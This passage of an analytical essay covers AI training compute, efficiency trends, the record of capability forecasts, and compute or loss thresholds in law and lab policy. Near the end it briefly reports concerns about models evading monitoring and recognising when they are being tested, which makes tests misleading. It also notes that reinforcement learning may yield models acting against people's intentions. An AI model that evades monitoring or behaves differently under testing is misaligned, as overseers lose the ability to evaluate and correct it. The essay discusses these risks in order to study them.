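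A company may also prefer to use its compute in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Its developer's methods may have been worse than those of its competitors.

However, budgets have grown much faster than the cost of the largest run. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 90 times the earlier rate. Over roughly the same period, Poleg's chart shows the cost of the most expensive run rising only tenfold. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used the equivalent of less than 7% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet for four months. A company with a strong reason to make a single run much larger could do so without waiting for new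 factories.

A tenfold increase by 2028 therefore seems to depend mainly on whether a company wants it. A hundredfold increase around 2030 would require several more years of rapid growth in chip production and spending. A thousandfold increase in physical compute is unlikely before the early 2030s, even at the fastest rate in the table, and would require far more investment than any AI company has made.

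### Effective compute

These calculations count operations, but a better training recipe can achieve the same result with fewer. Researchers express this improvement as effective compute, the amount an older recipe would need to match the result. If a new recipe matches an old one with a third of the compute, a 10²⁶ FLOP run using the new recipe has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Effective compute may matter as much as physical scale, and recently it may have mattered more. backslashN notes that McCandlish's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026 includes reinforcement learning, so those models took less than about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer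 might stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Patel and Han's experiment is the most direct attempt to find out where such gains come from. They estimated that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were worth 12.0 times the compute and better recipes 3.7 times. They tested combinations of recipes and data, ranging from GPT-2's design and data to those of the open model OLMo 2 and a heavily filtered copy of the web. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss on one text, which would favour the data sets most like that text.

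The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent. Adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so multiplying the two gains gives a rough combined gain of 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Large training runs tend to break down, for example when the updates to the parameters become uncontrollably large, and much of the research on model design went into preventing this. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure how much that research helped make runs of 10²⁶ FLOP possible. They also doubt the value of data selection in large models, because such models have room for mediocre text as well as good text, and because strict filtering would force a large run to repeat its text many times.

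### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the network design that language models commonly used before the transformer. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

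Extending the lines to 10²³ FLOP gives a combined gain of more than 20,000 times from all the improvements studied. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's correction to the balance of parameters and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the Chinchilla correction took years to arrive partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

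This would mean that some of the apparent progress from new inventions is the delayed benefit of a few old ones, which appears only as companies use more compute. If so, efficiency gains would slow when physical scaling slows. But Gundlach's largest runs used 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, so the result depends on extrapolating the trends by five or six orders of magnitude. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that the effect depends on how one measures progress. A company that compares training recipes every few months at its current scale would count little of this delayed benefit as new progress.

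Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its model matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro on unseen private code with 48 times less compute. That run used about half of GPT-3's compute and cost around $500,000. Magic also scaled its recipe up to a run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million and produced a model that did better than every downloadable base model the company tested.

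Magic's efficiency advantage varies with the text. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems, 120-fold on computer science papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Magic chose its data for coding and AI research, and its recipe did far less well on local news, world knowledge and law. A single multiplier for a recipe therefore doesn't show what the model was meant to be good at. Magic's lead over newer models is also smaller. Its advantage over Kimi K2 on code was 31-fold, but it cites figures suggesting that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

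Magic's runs also show diminishing returns to scale. On its private code, the loss in bits per byte fell from 0.246 to 0.222 to 0.202 to 0.194 as compute rose roughly tenfold each time. The last increase in compute reduced the loss by less than half as much as the one before, and the same happened on research papers and mathematics. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that each reduction will be only about a third smaller than the one before.

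Magic credits its recipe to dozens of changes to the model, the training method and the data. It found that many ideas that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones, so a developer needs fairly large experiments to learn which gains will carry over to larger models. Discovering an idea may take much less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that researchers could have made half of the innovations it catalogues using no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or no more than eight H100s.

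### How fast efficiency improves

Published estimates of the yearly gain, including their error margins, range from 1.1 to 300 times. Ho and colleagues estimated threefold a year in 2024, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. In 2025, another study led by Ho used three methods and got central estimates of 6, 10 and 20. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on some of these studies, offers a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

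Data on how quickly compute efficiency improves are poor because companies hide their compute and because benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing old models with new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses the second problem by placing models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Many estimates also assume that all companies are equally efficient at a given date. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of these estimates. Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year.

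Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that this result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily be more efficient than those two, so the result is weaker evidence of progress among the most efficient developers.

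Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9 times a year is well below most of these estimates. Their experiment covers only pretraining of small models with public recipes, while the other estimates draw on commercial models and often include some later training. The gap might reflect real progress that small experiments don't capture, or weak data behind the larger figures.

The time needed to reach a thousand times today's effective compute depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency gains. If the largest run keeps growing threefold a year and efficiency improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and reaches that level in two years. With twofold efficiency gains it takes almost four years, and with fiftyfold gains about 17 months. Physical compute alone, growing threefold a year, would take 6.3 years to increase a thousandfold.

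### What "ten times the scale" covers

A company can now multiply its training compute without improving the base model, by putting the increase into reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining used 90% of a run's compute and reinforcement learning used 10%. If total compute grows tenfold and all the extra goes to pretraining, pretraining compute grows 11-fold, which should remove about a third of the reducible loss. If all the extra goes to reinforcement learning, that stage's compute grows 91-fold and the base model's loss does not change, although the finished model may improve greatly. OpenAI has not said how it divided GPT-6 Astra's compute between the two stages.

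Reinforcement learning can also need more chips for the same number of operations. The model has to write its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time idle, waiting for data from memory. Nesov estimates that for large models, writing a token takes at least two to three times as much chip time as reading one. The table's assumption of 40% utilisation is therefore too high for a run that consists mostly of reinforcement learning.

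Larger models also take more compute to run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. A compute-optimal model trained with ten times the compute has 3.2 times the parameters, so it needs about 3.2 times as many operations per token. With a thousand times the training compute, it needs 32 times as many. Developers avoid much of this increase by training smaller models on more text. Patel and Han say that frontier models exceed the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 100 times. At that extreme, the tenfold run in the table would produce a model of 0.9 trillion parameters but would need 1,770 trillion tokens, about nine times Nesov's implied stock.

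Training also competes with other uses for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve users. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company with ten times the chips might use them to run more experiments, serve more customers or let its models work longer on each answer, without making its next base model any larger.

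## Forecasts of AI capabilities, their record and their use in rules

Since 2020, people have used scaling trends to argue about what AI will soon be able to do, and lawmakers and AI companies now base safety rules on similar reasoning. Most numerical forecasts that anyone has checked were too low, including some by people who took scaling seriously.

### The case for scaling in 2020

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Branwen argued that once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size, they can train larger versions on more data and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. A model first lowers its loss by learning easy patterns such as common words and grammar. After that, the remaining errors are rarer, such as a story in which a dead character starts talking. On this account, the last small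 reductions in loss matter most, because correcting these errors takes something closer to understanding but hardly lowers the average loss.

Training GPT-3 took an estimated $5 million of compute. In July 2020 the researcher Andy Jones argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger, since each was spending about $20 billion a year on research and as much again on capital investment. Jones called this an "overhang", meaning that companies could already build something far more powerful but hadn't realised it. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off such projects within months.

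Jones was right that companies could afford a hundredfold increase but too optimistic about how soon they would pay for one. Google's PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute in 2022, and GPT-4 used about 64 times as much in 2023. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used about 3,000 times as much. Branwen's argument is harder to assess because it gave a direction but no list of abilities and dates.

### Whether GPT-3 was on trend

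In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of AI, published a long debate about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected fast but continuous change that people could mostly foresee by extending trends. Yudkowsky expected the important changes to break from whatever trends people were watching. GPT-3 became a test case for their disagreement.

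Christiano thought GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions, supported him with a chart of language models' perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two of ordinary progress.

Branwen replied that perplexity was the wrong thing to plot. Branwen argued that a model that needed 0.95 bits per character on Penn Treebank was a toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.80 was useful, and that nobody could tell why from the numbers. Nor could anyone extend the line to find out which ability would come after programming, or at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. Branwen also asked who had predicted in 2018 what GPT-2 would do at 1.5 billion parameters, or that a model ten times larger would learn from examples in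 its prompt, and Barnett could not name anyone.

Barnett answered that people who trusted trends had mostly made no predictions about such abilities, rather than wrong ones. He also found it suspicious that the quantity that supposedly jumped was always the hard one to measure. In Google's tests of a chatbot, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were had risen almost in a straight line as its perplexity fell. Christiano offered to predict revenue or any benchmark. Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because he cared about milestones that people might be able to place on a trend line only afterwards.

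They did agree on one test a few months later. Christiano put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score, though neither solved the hardest problem. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but only by a factor of about two, and both men had thought a gold medal unlikely.

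The two camps mostly described different aspects of GPT-3. Its loss was roughly what the trend would have produced within a couple of years, but nobody had written down beforehand what a model with that loss could do.

### Forecasts with numbers

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. For MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. Both results fell outside the ranges the forecasters had thought 90% likely. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress than they did.

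The forecast for MATH was far too low mainly because of gains from further training and answer selection, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the next model's size alone. The record belonged to Minerva, which Google made by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text. PaLM alone scored 8.8%, less than the forecast. The extra training raised the score to 33.6%, and choosing the most common of many answers raised it to 50.3%.

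Four years later, forecasters were still making the same kind of mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table includes some of Todd's own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro of programming contest problems.

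| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
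| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. It even underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year.

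Todd traces the errors to two causes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread low scores. On the S-shaped curves that benchmark scores often follow, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, these steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a low score rise by two points and expects another two will therefore guess much too low.

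Scoring year-end 2026 forecasts in October makes forecasters look somewhat more pessimistic than they were, because a forecast can already have proved too low but can't yet have proved too high. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue may turn out to be too high. The misses are also not independent, because the spread of reasoning models raised mathematics, programming and time-horizon scores together. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

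### Which ability arrives at which loss

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Their examples of abrupt improvement included GPT-3's arithmetic and Gopher's score on MMLU. They saw a danger in this combination, because predictable loss makes a huge training run a safer investment and so gives companies good reason to build models whose abilities they can't foresee. Users can type anything into those models, and a developer cannot test every use before release.

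Later work has weakened the claim that new abilities appear abruptly, since some of the jumps looked gradual under finer scoring. But even the best prediction methods start from a named task, and none predicts from a model's planned loss which new abilities it will have.

When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where", as Mowshowitz reports. This is a little unfair to outside forecasters, who had never seen the loss figures. But even Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expects transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, says, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be".

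Even a complete record of past abilities and losses would soon go out of date, because later training changes what a model can do at a given loss. A table of GPT-4's abilities and loss would not have helped anyone predict the abilities of GPT-5.2, whose loss was almost the same.

### Trends that forecasters could use

Forecasts of models' general capability have been more accurate than forecasts of their specific abilities. One measure of general capability is METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a person takes to do the tasks a model can complete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. GPT-4 could complete 4-minute tasks in March 2023, o1 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and GPT-5 3-hour tasks in August 2025.

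Extrapolating from o1 with METR's original doubling time of seven months gives a time horizon of 88 minutes for August 2025, half of what GPT-5 achieved. METR's later estimate of three and a half months gives 3 hours and 15 minutes. The older trend's error of a factor of two is poor for a forecast eight months ahead, but much better than forecasting 12.7% when the result was 50.3%.

Forecasts from the Epoch Capabilities Index have a similar record. Extending the index's early rate of 8 points a year from GPT-4's score of 126 gives 148 for December 2025, but Epoch AI lists a score of 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro that month. This forecast was too low by about half a year of progress at the newer rate of about 15 points a year, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated from data up to late 2025. Extending the newer rate from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.1 in November 2025 gives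 about 157.5 for early March 2026 and 161 for June. The record scores in those months were 158.6 and 162.5.

A forecast based on a stable trend can still be far off for a single release. Anthropic fitted a line to its models' scores on its own index, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, a level the line would have reached five months later. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only one point above the line.

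Not every trend-based forecast was too low. Apollo Research used models' release dates to predict their ratings relative to each other, and those ratings to predict their benchmark scores. It forecast that the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the beginning of 2026. Some of the researchers thought the method was too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models compute for longer. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest programming models at the time, scored 80.9%.

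A government or company can use these trends to predict that next year's models will be much more capable, and roughly by how much. It can't use them to tell when a model is about to gain the ability to break into a hospital's network, because an index can rise by ten points with or without that ability.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish information about such a model when it releases it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with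 yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Both laws count compute used in later training as well as pretraining.

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure without knowing what the model will be able to do. That makes compute an attractive measure for lawmakers if abilities are hard to predict. But lawmakers who set a compute threshold also assume that models below it are less capable than models above it, and that assumption has become less accurate over time.

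Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, so they would not count as frontier models under California law, although 机器之心 reports that some of them advanced the frontier. Grok 4, a much weaker model released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would count. Anthropic may still have to follow the law because of other models it has trained. The European threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, but Magic's larger run produced a strong base model for code with only about a sixth of that.

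A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective each year, as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and 10²⁴ in 2027. If efficiency only doubles each year, the developer needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2027. Lowering the threshold to compensate would subject many small developers with unremarkable models to the rules.

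Both laws allow for some of this. The Commission can change the European threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027. Used this way, compute only determines which models get a closer look, so a poor correlation with ability does less harm than if the threshold determined which models were safe.

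### Testing at every step up

AI companies have tried to avoid relying on forecasts by testing often. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase. All three have since revised these policies.

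GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between two model sizes. If the loss on the answers followed a power law across that gap, testing a model at every doubling of compute would have shown accuracies of roughly 8%, 27%, 50%, 70% and 80%. Testing at every fourfold increase would have shown 8%, 50% and 80%. Testing at short intervals can reveal a gradual improvement that looks sudden when only released models are compared, which gives a company time to react. A real threshold would leave less time, and testers can still miss an ability that they didn't think to look for or failed to bring out with their prompts.

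Someone also has to measure effective compute. If the compute used in the largest training run triples each year and efficiency improves tenfold, effective compute quadruples in about five months. This would take nine months if efficiency only doubled each year, and just over three if it improved fiftyfold. A company can estimate its own efficiency better than outsiders can, for example by checking how much compute an older training recipe would need to reach the new model's loss. This method works for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning, which leaves the base model's loss unchanged. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies therefore also called for tests after every three months of other improvements, which requires no estimate of compute.

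### Pachocki's common limits

In September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he proposed that developers slow down by agreeing on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and not crossing a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the programs that now read a model's written-out reasoning for signs of misconduct. He also wants shared standards for testing models that reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses them.

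The proposal deals sensibly with unknown abilities, because a developer can stop training at a chosen loss even if nobody can predict what dangers a lower loss would bring. Loss also reflects better algorithms and data, which a compute threshold misses. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute for this reason.

The limit could apply very soon. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate that Cotra and Denain estimated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the pre-2026 rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in almost two and a half years. The date depends on how fast OpenAI improves its recipe, which is much harder to predict than the loss of a larger run that uses the same recipe.

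Companies would also have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models compress a page equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the page into 500 tokens and the other into 650, their losses per token are 2.00 and 1.54, so a limit on loss per token would stop the second model first. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing by bytes instead of tokens would correct it. It is harder to find a text that every company can use and none has trained on, since OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own private code.

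Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, objects to any limit based on models' capability, because developers held at a limit would keep discovering better algorithms, and progress could leap ahead once the limit ended or someone stole the results. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or, failing that, require a delay before companies deploy new models. Davidmanheim agrees that a rule about pretraining alone isn't enough and would first halt all training until developers agree on rules. A compute cap doesn't depend on predicting abilities, but better algorithms would weaken it, as they weaken the thresholds in law.

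### Kaplan's objections and alternative

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's proposal in December 2026 and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets out.

Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model's capabilities. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Of the objections to a loss limit, this one has the strongest support in the record of released models. It applies only to limits based on loss alone, and Pachocki had already asked for other measurements as well.

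Developers could also avoid the limit by making the loss look worse than it should without weakening the model. For example, a developer could put off lowering the learning rate at the end of the run, measure the base model's loss, and then lower the rate during later training. An auditor who knew the training recipe might catch this, but companies guard their recipes closely. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, unless a company sabotages it on purpose.

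Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Nobody has tried a limit on pretraining, so there is no direct evidence about how companies would respond. But OpenAI gained so much from reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3 that the incentive to use it is plain. Lorica notes that Anthropic also worries companies would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

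Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For the last, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI systems carry out themselves. It also proposes measuring how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute, and embedding outside evaluators in the company to check the numbers.

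Overall capability has the best forecasting record of the three, judging by Epoch's index. Setting a limit on such an index is harder than extending its trend, because a ten-point gain may not mean the same thing at 130 as at 170, and the benchmarks behind the index keep becoming too easy. The ability to evade monitoring is closer to the danger itself, but there is no comparable public record to extrapolate from. Tests of this ability may also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. In another safety test, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised this more often than Anthropic's smaller models did.

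Kaplan's additional measures also become available later in development than loss. A company can stop at the base model if its loss is too low, but it can measure a finished model's capability only after finishing it. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would therefore combine his measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period after a new model finishes training. The wait would give evaluators time to find unpredicted abilities before the company uses the model to help build the next one.
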